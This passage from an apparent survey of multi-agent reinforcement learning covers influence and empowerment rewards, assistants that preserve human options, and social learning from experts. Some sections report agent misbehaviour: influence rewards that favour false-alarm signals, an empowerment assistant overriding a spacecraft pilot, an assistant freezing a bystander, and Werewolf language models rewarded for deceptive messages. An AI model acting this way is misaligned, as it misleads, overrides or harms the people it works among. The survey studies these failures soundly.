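Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the reward in Cleanup and Harvest, with five agents in each game. They searched over many training settings, then ran each method with its best settings on five random seeds. In Harvest, they discarded any run in which an agent never learned to collect apples, because one fewer harvester makes the orchard last longer and inflates the group's score. The table shows the final total reward, with the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues for comparison.

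| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the standard learners, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. However, influence-rewarded agents do not need to see everyone's rewards, as inequity-averse agents do.

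In the first experiment, some agents were influencers, which acted first, and the others could see their actions before responding. The training program calculated influence directly from the partners' policies. To check whether seeing the actions was enough, the researchers also trained agents that could see them but received no influence reward. These agents did better than standard learners but worse than those with the reward. In Cleanup, the best setting had one influencer and also rewarded its partners for being influenced, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding the influencer.

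One influencer in Cleanup moved around the map only when it was going after an apple, while the other agents wandered as they waited for apples to grow. When the influencer set off towards an apple outside a partner's view, the partner could infer that an apple was there, and its action probabilities changed. When the influencer did not head for the apple patch, an agent cleaning the river could tell that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees.

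The signal probably developed because the partners were themselves learning to collect apples. They had no reason to respond to an influencer that moved at random, but watching one that moved only towards apples could help them find apples, which gave it more influence.

In a simpler game, the reward also led an agent to help another without being asked. One agent was trapped in a box, while the other could open the box or eat from an unlimited supply of apples. A standard learner never opened the box, but an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes, usually within the first few steps. Its influence rose sharply when it did.

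The second experiment added messages. At each step, every agent sent a symbol that the others received at the next step. The symbols had no built-in meaning, and earlier studies had found that self-interested agents learn little from this kind of channel. Each agent had separate policies for acting and for choosing symbols. Both learned from the environment's reward, but only the symbol policy could also learn from the influence reward. The comparison agents had the same network but no influence reward.

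Agents with the influence reward learned faster and earned more for most of training in both games. In Cleanup, the best setting had $\alpha=0$ for messages, so the message policy learned from influence alone. Influence can therefore be enough to train useful messages. The search changed several settings at once, so this result does not show that adding apple rewards would make the messages worse.

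Influence was also concentrated, exceeding an agent's average in fewer than 10 per cent of steps. In those steps, the symbols were closely linked to what partners did next. The comparison agents' messages had almost no such link.

In the third experiment, agents no longer needed access to their partners' policies. Each agent learned a model that predicted what its partners would do next from their previous actions and its own view. It then used the model to estimate how they would have responded to each of its alternative actions. Agents received the influence reward only for partners they could see, because predictions about partners they could not see were less reliable. This restriction may also have encouraged agents to stay close together.

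Learning to predict partners can help an agent even if it never uses the predictions to calculate a reward, because the training can improve what its network represents. This kind of extra training objective is called an auxiliary loss. Jaques and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss alone improved on standard learning, and that adding the influence reward improved results further.

Other researchers have found smaller benefits. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues described earlier, agents rewarded for influence did only slightly better than selfish learners in Cleanup, though training was short. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, combined curiosity with empowerment, a family of rewards that includes influence. It found no conclusive evidence of a benefit in Cleanup or Harvest when agents learned with PPO, a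 widely used policy-gradient method. The thesis did not tune the training settings, whereas Jaques and colleagues searched over them extensively.

### When influence harms the partner

An agent can change its partner's behaviour without helping it. An agent that blocks a doorway forces its partner to take another route, and may be rewarded for that influence. In the box game, the special action freed the partner, but an action that trapped a free partner could also change its behaviour sharply. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions may be uncooperative.

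The researchers argue that messages avoid this problem because a listener can ignore them. The listener's actions are trained only on the environment's reward, so it should respond to a message only if doing so helps it earn more. A speaker that lies repeatedly should lose its influence, though they caution that this may not hold when agents meet only once.

This argument shows that a listener should benefit on average from listening, but not that the speaker will be honest. Suppose apples are present in the north 30 per cent of the time, and a trip there gains 1 point if there are apples and loses 1 point otherwise. With no information, the listener does best to stay where it is. If a speaker signals exactly when apples are present, the listener follows the signal and earns an average of 0.3 points per opportunity.

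If the speaker also signals 30 per cent of the time when there are no apples, it signals 51 per cent of the time overall, and 59 per cent of its signals are correct. The listener's average falls to 0.09 points, but it still gains by following the signals, and it has no reason to stop until the speaker signals in more than 43 per cent of cases without apples. The speaker's average influence rises from 0.61 to 0.69 nats, because the listener, by following the signals, now goes almost as often as it stays. The influence reward can therefore favour false alarms even when the listener is free to ignore them and the two meet repeatedly.

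Jaques and colleagues also found that agents influenced more by messages tended to earn more. Across 100 combinations of training settings and seeds, the correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But settings that help agents learn could increase both influence and earnings. Messages can also help a listener without being fully honest, since the listener in the example earns more by listening to a partly dishonest speaker than by ignoring it. Scrambling the messages to a trained listener would test whether they help it, and comparing its earnings with those of a fully informed listener would show how much better the messages could be.

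In some games, researchers deliberately reward agents for harmful influence. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) uses Werewolf, in which a few players are secretly wolves and the group votes on whom to exile. Its influence objective rewards a wolf's message if it makes the non-wolves suspect one another or stops them from voting for wolves.

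*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) weights the influence reward by the influenced agent's reward to improve exploration. This rewards the agent more for influence that coincides with a good outcome for its partner, but it again requires information about the partner's reward.

### Keeping a partner's strategy stable

An agent can also benefit when its partner keeps doing the same thing. When two volleyball players could both reach a ball, one can step back to show that the other should take it. If they keep to this arrangement, each needs to learn to play with only one strategy from the other.

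Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, reward an agent for preventing changes in its partner's strategy. The agent and its partner meet repeatedly, and what the agent does in one meeting affects the strategy the partner uses in the next. The agent cannot observe the strategy, so a network learns to summarize the last meeting in a form, $z$, that helps predict states and rewards in the next one. The reward is

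$$R=(1-\beta)R_{\mathrm{task}}-\beta\,d(z^j,z^{j-1})$$

The distance $d$ measures how much the estimated strategy has changed between meetings. A simpler version often gave a more consistent signal. In this version, the agent groups strategies into categories, and $d$ is 1 if the category has changed and 0 otherwise.

In one of seven simulated tasks, a fast car repeatedly had to pass a slower one before an obstacle. If the fast car moved left early enough, the slower car moved right next time. Otherwise, the slower car moved into whichever lane the fast car had used before. The agent with the stability reward learned to pass on the left and was the only one to avoid all collisions.

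In another task, an agent had to reach a goal named by a speaker whose code kept changing. The speaker kept the same code if the agent came close to the speaker. Agents with the stability reward learned to detour to the speaker, even though this took them away from the goal. They outperformed agents that could observe the speaker's strategy directly, because those agents had to keep learning new codes.

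In a game with three possible strategies, a weight on stability, $\beta$, between 0.4 and 0.8 worked best. With a lower weight, the agent did not learn to stabilize its partner, and with a higher one, it neglected the task. Wang and colleagues scripted the partners, usually made their strategies equally good for the agent, and did not test with people. The reward doesn't include the partner's interests, so a stable strategy may suit the agent but not its partner.

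### Whose options count

Empowerment, another general motive, measures how much an agent's actions can affect its future. Formally, it is the greatest possible mutual information between a sequence of the agent's actions, $A$, and the state that results after $T$ steps:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(A\mid s)} I(A;S_T\mid s)$$

If actions have predictable results, an agent's empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can reach. An agent locked in a cupboard with one reachable state has an empowerment of $\ln 1=0$, while an agent that can reach any of eight rooms has $\ln 8\approx2.08$ nats. The related influence reward measures an agent's control over its partners' actions instead of over its own future.

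*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that maximize their own empowerment with agents that maximize a partner's. It calculates their actions from a model of the physics instead of training them with reinforcement learning. In one system, an elastic cord joins the tips of two pendulums, and each agent can turn only its own pendulum. An agent has a lot of control when its pendulum is upright, because a small push can send the pendulum either way.

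When both agents maximized their own empowerment, a much stronger agent held its pendulum upright and prevented the weaker one from doing the same. Agents of similar strength could sometimes raise both pendulums together. When one agent maximized its partner's empowerment instead, the partner could raise its pendulum upright with less strength than it needed alone.

In another simulation, 125 agents tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Without empowerment, they all ended up facing the same way. When each maximized its own empowerment, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions, which preserved more control over their headings.

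Shah and colleagues had 99 agents in a group of 100 maximize the empowerment of the remaining agent, the leader. The followers lined up with one another, while the leader moved against them. The leader gained freedom to choose its own direction, but the followers gave up much of theirs. The researchers did not design these formations, but they chose whose empowerment to maximize and which part of the state to measure, in this case each agent's heading.

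### Helping people keep their options open

An assistant can use a person's empowerment to help them without working out what they want. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add it to the assistant's reward:

$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\mathrm{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\mathrm{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{human}}(s_h)$$

The original reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\mathrm{emp}}$ sets how much the person's empowerment counts.

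They first tested this with a simulated person surrounded by heavy blocks. The assistant could move the blocks and see the person, but not the person's goal. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of movement and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. They compared this assistant with one that tried to infer the goal from the person's movements, and ran each condition with 100 randomly chosen goals.

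When the person started in the centre and the assistant considered only two possible goals, one of them correct, the inferring assistant always succeeded and took an average of 2.57 steps. Its success rate fell to 55 per cent if the correct goal was missing from the list and to 50 per cent if every space was a possible goal. The empowerment-based assistant always succeeded but took 4.8 steps. The inferring assistant sometimes put a block on the real goal, and the person then waited beside the block, giving no further clues. An empowerment-based assistant would have a reason to move the block even without knowing that it covered the goal.

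Du and colleagues had 20 people share control of a simulated spacecraft with an assistant that could not see the landing site. Full empowerment was too slow to calculate, so they instead used how widely the spacecraft's final positions varied across ten random simulations. Participants landed successfully in 33 per cent of attempts with this assistant and 17 per cent when the assistant learned only from the task. They also found parts of the task easier and reported having more control on average, but the difference in reported control was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

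The assistant mainly helped by slowing and stabilizing the spacecraft. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant often overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering. The pilot wanted to land, but landing gives up options that hovering preserves. An assistant that only maximizes empowerment cannot tell when a person is ready to give up other options for the one they want.

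Later methods make empowerment usable in more complicated settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains representations of actions and future states, then compares them with and without the person's action. The assistant receives a larger reward when the person's action affects the future more. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants, which often start with useful suggestions but then write functions the user didn't want. An empowering assistant might write routine code and let the user decide what comes next. This method requires no human feedback during training, unlike methods that learn when to help from people's judgements.

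### Effects on bystanders

Helping one person can reduce another's options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this in small grid worlds with a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The assistant learns either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer and support the user's goal. The paper counts a bystander as disempowered if it has less empowerment than it would with an assistant that acts at random. The researchers tested each level of ability in 100 layouts.

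| What the assistant can do | User's empowerment | User's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The percentages show how often the bystander was disempowered. The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with help for the user. The empowerment-based assistant calculated the user's options as if the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

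An assistant could also disempower a bystander by doing nothing. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant did not move the box because doing so would not help the user. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box. The percentages therefore include cases where the assistant failed to help the bystander, as well as cases where it left the bystander worse off than with no assistant.

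Yang and colleagues then tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weight. They tested this objective on 106 layouts where an assistant focused on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. Designers would still have to decide how much each person's options should count, and the assistant could include a bystander only if it knew what actions that person could take.

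## Learning to use other agents' behaviour as a cue

An influence reward encourages an agent to change what its partners do. But an agent can also benefit from partners it has no effect on, because their behaviour shows what works. A newcomer to a building can find the exit by following someone who knows the way, even if that person has no interest in helping. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) asked whether an agent rewarded only for its own task would learn to use experts' behaviour in this way. The agents and experts were in the same environment, but they did not share rewards or network weights and could not read one another's observations or actions. The experts gained nothing by teaching, and copying helped a novice only if it led to more reward.

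In ordinary imitation learning, a developer records an expert's observations and actions and trains a network to reproduce the actions. A novice in this experiment has no access to such records and can learn from the expert only by watching it when it is in view. The novice also has to discover that the expert is worth watching. Ndousse and colleagues found that agents trained with standard reinforcement learning usually fail to learn from experts in this way.

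### Why a demonstration can teach nothing

Suppose an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal behind it, and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. There are plenty of keys and the door closes after each agent, so an expert that goes through does not make the task easier for a novice. But the novice sees an open door, which it would rarely produce by moving at random.

The policy-gradient update described earlier scales each change to the network's weights by the advantage, but the simplest version uses $R_t$, the discounted reward that the novice collects after step $t$. If the novice does not reach the goal in an episode, every $R_t$ is zero, so the weights do not change, even though the novice saw the door open. Methods that use an advantage have the same problem once the network has learned to predict no reward, because a return of zero then matches the prediction and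 the advantage is zero.

Q-learning does slightly better at first. It estimates the return $Q(o,a)$ from taking action $a$ after observation $o$, and moves each estimate towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(o',a')$, where $r$ is the reward received and $o'$ is the next observation. Early in training the estimates are small random numbers, so this update links the network's representations of successive observations, and the novice may learn something about how doors open. But after many unrewarded episodes, all the estimates approach zero. The target for the open door is then $0+\gamma\cdot0=0$, so the network can output zero without distinguishing an open door from a wall.

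### Predicting the next observation

Ndousse and colleagues gave the novice something to learn from in unrewarded episodes. They added layers to its network that predict the next observation, $\hat o_{t+1}$, from the current observation and the novice's action. The auxiliary loss is the average size of the error:

$$L_{\mathrm{aux}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\lvert o_{t+1}-\hat o_{t+1}\rvert$$

The prediction layers and the policy share the image-processing layers and the memory that carries information from step to step. When the expert opens the door, the novice's prediction is wrong, and the error changes the shared layers even though the novice has received no reward. To reduce the error, the network has to represent doors, keys and the way the expert moves, since the next image shows the expert's next step.

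Jaques and colleagues' auxiliary loss, described earlier, trained agents to predict their partners' actions, so the training program had to supply those actions. Predicting the next image requires neither those actions nor labels for the pixels that belong to another agent. It also does not reward copying, so if following a partner leads to low reward, the policy can learn to avoid that partner while the network continues to predict the partner's movements.

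### Goal Cycle

Ndousse and colleagues tested the method in Goal Cycle, a 13-by-13 grid with three goal tiles that look the same. Agents earn reward by visiting the tiles repeatedly in the correct order. They cannot see this order, and it changes from episode to episode. The first goal an agent reaches always earns it 1 point. After that, the agent earns 1 point for each goal it visits in the correct order and loses 1.5 points for each wrong one.

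The penalty discourages exploration early in training. After the first goal, an agent that picks one of the other two at random has an even chance of being right, so its average reward for that step is $(1-1.5)/2=-0.25$. An agent that remembered the result could use it to collect reward for the rest of the episode, but an untrained agent has not learned to do that, so it does better in the short run by visiting one goal and stopping.

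The researchers chose the penalty for this effect, because people and animals tend to learn from others when finding out for themselves is difficult or dangerous. When they removed the penalty, agents had little reason to rely on experts and learned policies similar to the experts' own.

The designers also made success visible. Each agent has a running total of recent reward:

$$c_t=\begin{cases}0.99\,c_{t-1}+r_t & \text{if } r_t\ge0\\ 0 & \text{if } r_t<0\end{cases}$$

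The agent's colour shifts from red towards blue as $c_t$ rises, fades back slowly when the agent earns nothing, and resets after a penalty. The share of blue is $1/(1+e^{-c_t})$. Taken literally, this formula makes an agent with a total of zero half blue, although the paper describes it as red. Three correct goals in quick succession bring the share to about 95 per cent. The cue imitates prestige, which people and some animals use to choose whom to learn from.

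The experts were themselves trained agents. Agents that started with the full penalty learned to avoid every goal after the first, so the researchers started the experts with a small penalty and gradually raised it.

### Results by seed

Ndousse and colleagues trained each kind of novice from five random seeds. All the novices that trained alone with the prediction loss stopped after one goal, for a return of at most 1, and so did all those that trained beside experts without an auxiliary loss.

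Novices with both did much better on average, but only some seeds reached or exceeded the experts' score, and the rest failed entirely. The successful novices also outscored agents trained by imitation learning, which had direct access to the experts' observations and actions.

The paper is inconsistent about which auxiliary loss produced the best results. The researchers trained some novices to predict the next observation and others, for comparison, to reconstruct the current one. According to the main text, the prediction loss led to higher performance, and most seeds trained with it beat the experts. But according to the caption of the results graph, it was the reconstruction loss with which four of five seeds beat the experts. The caption probably uses the wrong label, because the appendix also applies the reconstruction label to agents whose next-observation prediction loss it plots.

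According to the main text, reconstruction also helped, though less. Reconstructing an image requires the network to represent the expert but not to predict where it will go, so some of the benefit may come from representing the expert rather than from predicting its movement. The key-and-door argument also doesn't describe Goal Cycle exactly, because the first goal always gives a reward and so the novices' gradients were not always zero. That reward taught them to visit one goal, and they then had to learn that watching an expert made a second visit safe.

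The best novices outscored their experts by waiting while an expert tried the goals and incurred any penalties, then following it once it had found the correct order. This is another form of free-riding, because no one would discover the order if every agent waited.

Less skilled experts helped novices less. Novices trained alongside them still did better than novices trained alone, but outperformed the experts in only one seed in five.

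### Transfer to new mazes

An agent that had only memorized how its experts moved in Goal Cycle would be of little use elsewhere, so Ndousse and colleagues tested trained agents in three new environments, with new experts to watch and no further training. One was a version of Goal Cycle with four goals, which has six possible orders instead of two. The others were a 17-by-17 grid called Four Rooms and a 19-by-19 maze, each with a single goal hidden by walls.

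Social learners, agents that had learned to take cues from experts, outperformed agents trained alone or by imitation in all three environments. The original three-goal experts did badly in the maze and with four goals, which they repeatedly visited in the wrong order. Agents trained by imitation did even worse than those experts in every case. The imitators had learned what a particular expert did in a particular game, whereas the social learners could use a new expert's movements to find their way.

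In another maze test, Ndousse and colleagues added two agents that moved at random. The social learners still beat the other methods, so they were not following every moving agent indiscriminately. They could have distinguished the experts from the random agents by route or by colour. The researchers left the study of learning without the colour cue to future work, so the experiments do not show how much the social learners relied on it.

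### Growing dependence on experts

Watching experts can leave an agent unable to perform well without them. Ndousse and colleagues tracked one successful seed through training and regularly tested it without experts. It did well alone at first, but after about 500,000 episodes its score without experts began to fall, even as its score with them kept rising. By the end of training, it followed experts when they were present and avoided exploring when they were not.

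Nothing in training discouraged this, because experts were present in every episode. The researchers took the agent as it was at about 500,000 episodes and continued its training with 75 per cent solo episodes and 25 per cent episodes that included experts. The agent kept its ability to play alone and performed about as well with experts as the agent that had always trained with them, both with three goals and with four.

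It also played better alone than agents that had trained only alone, which had started with the full penalty and never got past the first goal. The experts learned the game under a gradually increasing penalty, so social training is not the only way around the exploration problem. The evidence for combining solo and social experience comes from one seed and one mixing ratio, and the researchers note that they did not compare other ways of combining the two.

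Mixing whole episodes still does not teach an agent to remember what it saw an expert do and use it after the expert leaves. A person who follows a colleague to the exit once, for example, should be able to find it again the next day.

### Remembering a demonstration

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained an agent to do this in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023). They define cultural transmission as an agent picking up information from another in real time and still being able to use it after the other has gone. Their environment, GoalCycle3D, is a version of Goal Cycle set in a simulated landscape with hills and obstacles. The agent moves continuously and senses its surroundings with 196 simulated laser beams.

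The rewards are similar to those in Goal Cycle, except that the agent loses 1 point for a wrong goal and can follow the correct order in either direction. With $n$ goals, a randomly chosen order is correct with probability $2/(n-1)!$, or one in three with four goals and one in twelve with five. The laser beams give the colour of goals but not of other players, so the agent cannot tell from colour whether its partner is successful.

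The agent is called MEDAL-ADR, after the parts of its training:

- Memory (M) is a recurrent network with 512 units that carries information from one step to the next.
- The expert (E) is a hand-written bot that knows the correct order and walks it.
- Expert dropout (D) makes the bot disappear and reappear during an episode. At each step there is a small probability that it switches between visible and hidden. In the main experiment this began at 20 in 1,800, which gives a switch every 90 steps on average in an episode of 1,800 steps.
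- The attention loss (AL) is an auxiliary loss for predicting where the other player is, relative to the agent. The simulator supplies the true position for training, but the agent's policy never receives it.
- Automatic domain randomization (ADR) varies the size of the world, the terrain, the obstacles, the bot's speed and the dropout rate. It widens the range of each when the agent is learning well from the expert and narrows it when the agent struggles.

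The agent learns on two timescales. Reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the network's weights, and the main training run took more than 300 hours at about 4 million steps an hour. After training, the weights stay fixed. When the agent faces a new landscape and a new order, it stores in its recurrent memory what the expert shows it, within a single episode.

### Measuring what the expert passed on

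A high score does not show that an agent learned anything from an expert, since it might have found the order by itself. Bhoopchand and colleagues therefore compare the agent's scores on the same task when the expert stays for the whole episode ($A_{\mathrm{full}}$), leaves halfway through ($A_{\mathrm{half}}$) or never appears ($A_{\mathrm{solo}}$). With $E$ for the expert's own score, cultural transmission is

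$$\mathrm{CT}=\frac12\cdot\frac{A_{\mathrm{full}}-A_{\mathrm{solo}}}{E}+\frac12\cdot\frac{A_{\mathrm{half}}-A_{\mathrm{solo}}}{E}$$

Suppose the expert scores 20. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores 20, 10 and 0 in the three conditions, so its transmission is $0.5+0.25=0.75$. An agent that also remembers the order perfectly scores 20, 20 and 0, so its transmission is 1. An agent that can solve the task alone scores about the same in all three conditions, so its transmission is near 0 however good it is.

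Intermediate transmission values are ambiguous. An agent that scores 16, 14 and 0 follows imperfectly and remembers quite well, but its transmission is also 0.75. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the same work, acknowledges this weakness and adds separate tests of memory.

In a small, flat world with four goals and no domain randomization, the metric showed four stages of learning. At first the agent learned to move and scored little. It then began to follow the bot, and transmission rose to 0.75. Next it learned to remember the order after the bot disappeared, and transmission approached 1. Finally it learned to work out the order by testing the goals itself, so transmission fell back towards 0 while its score kept rising. It then scored more than the bot, which wasted time by walking through the centre of each sphere when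 touching the edge was enough.

This is the reverse of Goal Cycle, where the agent became more dependent on the expert as training went on. Dropout likely contributed to this agent's independence by giving it regular practice without the expert. An agent trained without any expert never learned to test the goals, so following the expert appears to have helped the agent learn to act independently.

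Domain randomization prevents the last stage. When the researchers gradually enlarged the world, the tasks kept getting harder, so the agent still needed the bot and transmission stayed above 0.7 throughout. A designer can therefore influence whether an agent becomes independent or keeps following by changing how quickly the tasks get harder.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested each ingredient by leaving it out, with ten seeds for each version. The first tests used five goals in simple worlds. When the expert, the memory or the attention loss was missing, the agent's score and cultural transmission were both zero. The agent trained without an expert learned to avoid the goals, and the one trained without the attention loss treated the expert as background noise.

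*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports that the agent learned to follow with less training without dropout, but it could not continue after the bot left. Bhoopchand and colleagues present this version as similar to the earlier method of Ndousse and colleagues. However, it used the attention loss where the earlier method used next-observation prediction, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of dropout than for which method is better.

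In more complex worlds, an agent that trained at the final difficulty from the start hardly learned. Sampling at random from the whole range of difficulty worked on some tasks, and adjusting the range to the agent's progress worked best.

The researchers call the ingredients a minimal set. The tests show that each was needed in this environment with this learning algorithm, but the researchers suggest that the attention loss might be unnecessary where the expert is easier to notice or the algorithm is more powerful.

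### The two-option test

An agent might do better beside an expert without using any information from it. For example, the mere presence of another player could prompt the agent to start exploring. Psychologists who study imitation in animals control for this by choosing a task with two equally good solutions and showing each animal only one. If the animals mostly use the solution they saw, they must have used information from the demonstration.

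Agents in GoalCycle3D can go around the goals in either direction, which makes it possible to test whether they follow what a bot demonstrates. Bhoopchand and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which the bot demonstrated one direction or the other. In every correct cycle the agent completed, it went the same way as the bot. The agent was clearly using the content of the demonstration, though it also copied incorrect demonstrations.

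To test the agent's memory, the researchers had the bot demonstrate for 900 steps and then left the agent alone for nine more periods of the same length. The agent continued to perform well for several of these periods, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. It could have remembered either the order of the goals or a path across the landscape. Moving the goals when the bot left would distinguish the two, but the researchers did not try this.

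### Human demonstrators

The agent was trained without human data, so a human demonstrator tested its ability to generalize. A member of the research team who knew the correct order played each test task alone, and the researchers replayed the recorded route beside the agent. Unlike the bot, the human took a few seconds to get oriented and did not repeat exactly the same path on each cycle.

The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* reports a transmission of 0.85 in empty worlds with four goals, even though the best agents had never trained with four. Transmission was lower with five goals. An agent that followed perfectly but had no memory would score below 0.85, so the agent must have retained some of what the human had shown it.

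The result covers one person's recorded routes, and Bhoopchand and colleagues accept that it supports no statistical claim about people in general. The recordings also could not react to the agent, whereas a live demonstrator might slow down, wait or become annoyed at being followed.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* tested whether the agent could learn from an imperfect bot by adding random noise to the bot's movements. The agent had never experienced this noise in training. It could still remember the route with up to 30 per cent noise, but at 50 per cent it could follow the bot and no longer remember the route afterwards.

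### Neurons that register the expert

Bhoopchand and colleagues also looked for social information inside the network. They recorded the 512 memory values over 200 episodes and trained a simple classifier to predict from these values whether the expert was present. The weight the classifier gave each value showed which ones it used.

A few units carried more than 90 per cent of the weight. The activations of these "social neurons" changed sharply in size or sign when the bot appeared or disappeared. An agent trained without the attention loss had no unit that passed the researchers' threshold. The researchers also found a unit that became active whenever the agent was inside a goal sphere, regardless of whether the expert was present or the goal gave a reward.

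The researchers replaced the social neurons' values with random ones and measured how the classifier's accuracy changed. This tests where the information is stored, but not whether the agent acts on it. To test that, they would have needed to alter the neurons during play and see whether the agent stopped following or tried to follow a bot that wasn't there. The attention loss trained the network to represent the other player's position, so these neurons are also unsurprising.

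### When watching others cannot pay

The supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission* argues that reinforcement learning cannot produce this behaviour if the agent sees the full state of the environment, its reward does not depend on what the expert does, and its learning is tabular. Tabular learning stores a separate value for every state and action.

Suppose $w$ is the state of the world, including the correct order of the goals, and $e$ is what the expert is doing. If the expert neither helps nor hinders the agent, the best achievable value of an action is

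$$Q(w,e,a)=r(w,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}Q(w',e',a')\right]$$

On the last step of an episode, the value is just $r(w,a)$, which does not depend on $e$. The values one step earlier combine $r(w,a)$ with these last-step values, so they do not depend on $e$ either, and the same holds back to the first step. Two states that differ only in the expert's behaviour therefore have the same values, and the agent gains nothing by responding to the difference.

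GoalCycle3D does not meet two of these conditions. The agent cannot see the correct order, so the expert's route gives it information it lacks. The agent also uses a neural network, so what it learns from one expert's route affects how it responds to similar routes. Hiding the order is the more fundamental change, because a table with an entry for every possible history of observations could in principle also learn to follow an expert. The network makes this learning practical, since such a table would be far too large to fill.

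Earlier experiments fit this argument. According to Ndousse and colleagues, Borsa and colleagues found that learning with a scripted expert was better than solitary learning only when the expert had information hidden from the learner. The experts in Goal Cycle started each episode without such information, but they revealed the hidden order as they explored.

According to the supplement, other agents cannot reduce the best return an agent could achieve, since it could always ignore them. This holds only if they don't limit what the agent can do or earn. In Harvest, an agent's partners can deplete the orchard even if it ignores them.

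### What the agents learned and what the designers supplied

In both projects, the agents learned when to follow. The Goal Cycle agents learned to wait until an expert had found the order, and MEDAL-ADR learned to continue after its expert had gone. The designers didn't write these rules or reward following itself, but they made following easy to discover and nearly always beneficial.

| | Goal Cycle | GoalCycle3D |
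|---|---|---|
| Expert | Agents trained with a rising penalty | A scripted bot that knows the order |
| Sign of success | Colour based on recent reward | None visible to the agent |
| Help with noticing the expert | Prediction of the next observation | Prediction of the expert's position |
| Practice without the expert | Separate solo episodes | Absences during an episode |

With the colour cue, a learner doesn't have to work out for itself which agents are worth watching, as it normally would. GoalCycle3D has no such cue, but the agent doesn't need one because its only partner in training is almost always right. Training therefore gave MEDAL-ADR no incentive to learn to judge competence. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a range of experts, including unreliable ones and ones with different objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy and when to explore alone.

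The attention loss gives the network a stronger hint than next-observation prediction does. A network trained to predict the next image has to learn on its own that some of the moving pixels are other agents, while the attention loss directly trains it to track the other player. The attention loss also needs the other player's true position during training. A simulator can supply this, but a robot in a kitchen would need separate equipment to locate the cook.

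The experts also earned reward for the same things as the learners, so a learner could reach its own goal by following an expert's route and never had to work out what the expert was trying to do. If their goals differed, copying would lead the learner to the wrong place, and it would have to infer the expert's strategy before it could use what it saw.

Bhoopchand and colleagues note that their method also assumes that the first reward is easy to find, all the goals are visible, episodes are short, the correct order never changes during an episode, and every mistake is reversible. They expect similar methods to work in other tasks built from repeated sequences of choices, such as cooking, but did not test any of these tasks.

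### Later experiments

A richer environment is a harder test of whether agents will learn to watch experts. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) placed trained experts beside a new agent and updated only the new agent. Some new agents could see the experts throughout each episode, some for only 50 steps, and some not at all. All three groups accomplished almost the same amount. Cultural transmission was near zero, with or without an auxiliary loss modelled on that of Ndousse and colleagues.

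An auxiliary loss and competent experts are therefore not always enough for agents to learn from others. One possible reason is that an agent in a large world may rarely have an expert in view, and the paper then examines how often the agents could see one another. Another possible reason is that the new agents could make progress without help. In Goal Cycle, by contrast, the penalty discouraged learning alone so strongly that agents had much more to gain from watching experts.

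Many models of social learning have the learner infer an expert's beliefs or values from its actions. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) examines whether simpler forms of social learning can give an agent useful knowledge of how its environment works. Its simulated agents search for rewards in a space whose layout can change, either alone or while observing an expert, and they do not explicitly infer what the expert thinks or wants.

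*Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) studies bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it does not know. The tasks are new to every agent, so there is no expert to provide a reliable demonstration. A partner may still have learned something useful from its own attempts, but the agent has to decide how much weight to give that partner's choices.

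## Learning to respond to other agents' intentions and strategies

When two drivers on either side of an empty lane both start to move into it, each has to guess what the other will do next, and copying the other driver does not help. Designers differ in how much they help artificial agents make such guesses. Some specify the goals a partner may have and how to infer them, while others supply only the history of play and a varied set of training partners.

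### A belief about each partner's goal

*Intent-aware Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Qi and Zhu, 2018) simulates three aerial robots watching over a town. People walk in and head either for a building or for an exit. When someone enters a building, the robots that see this happen share a reward of 1, and if none does, all the robots share a loss of 1. Each robot chooses a place or person to watch. Its best choice depends on where the people are going and what the other robots intend to watch, neither of which it can observe.

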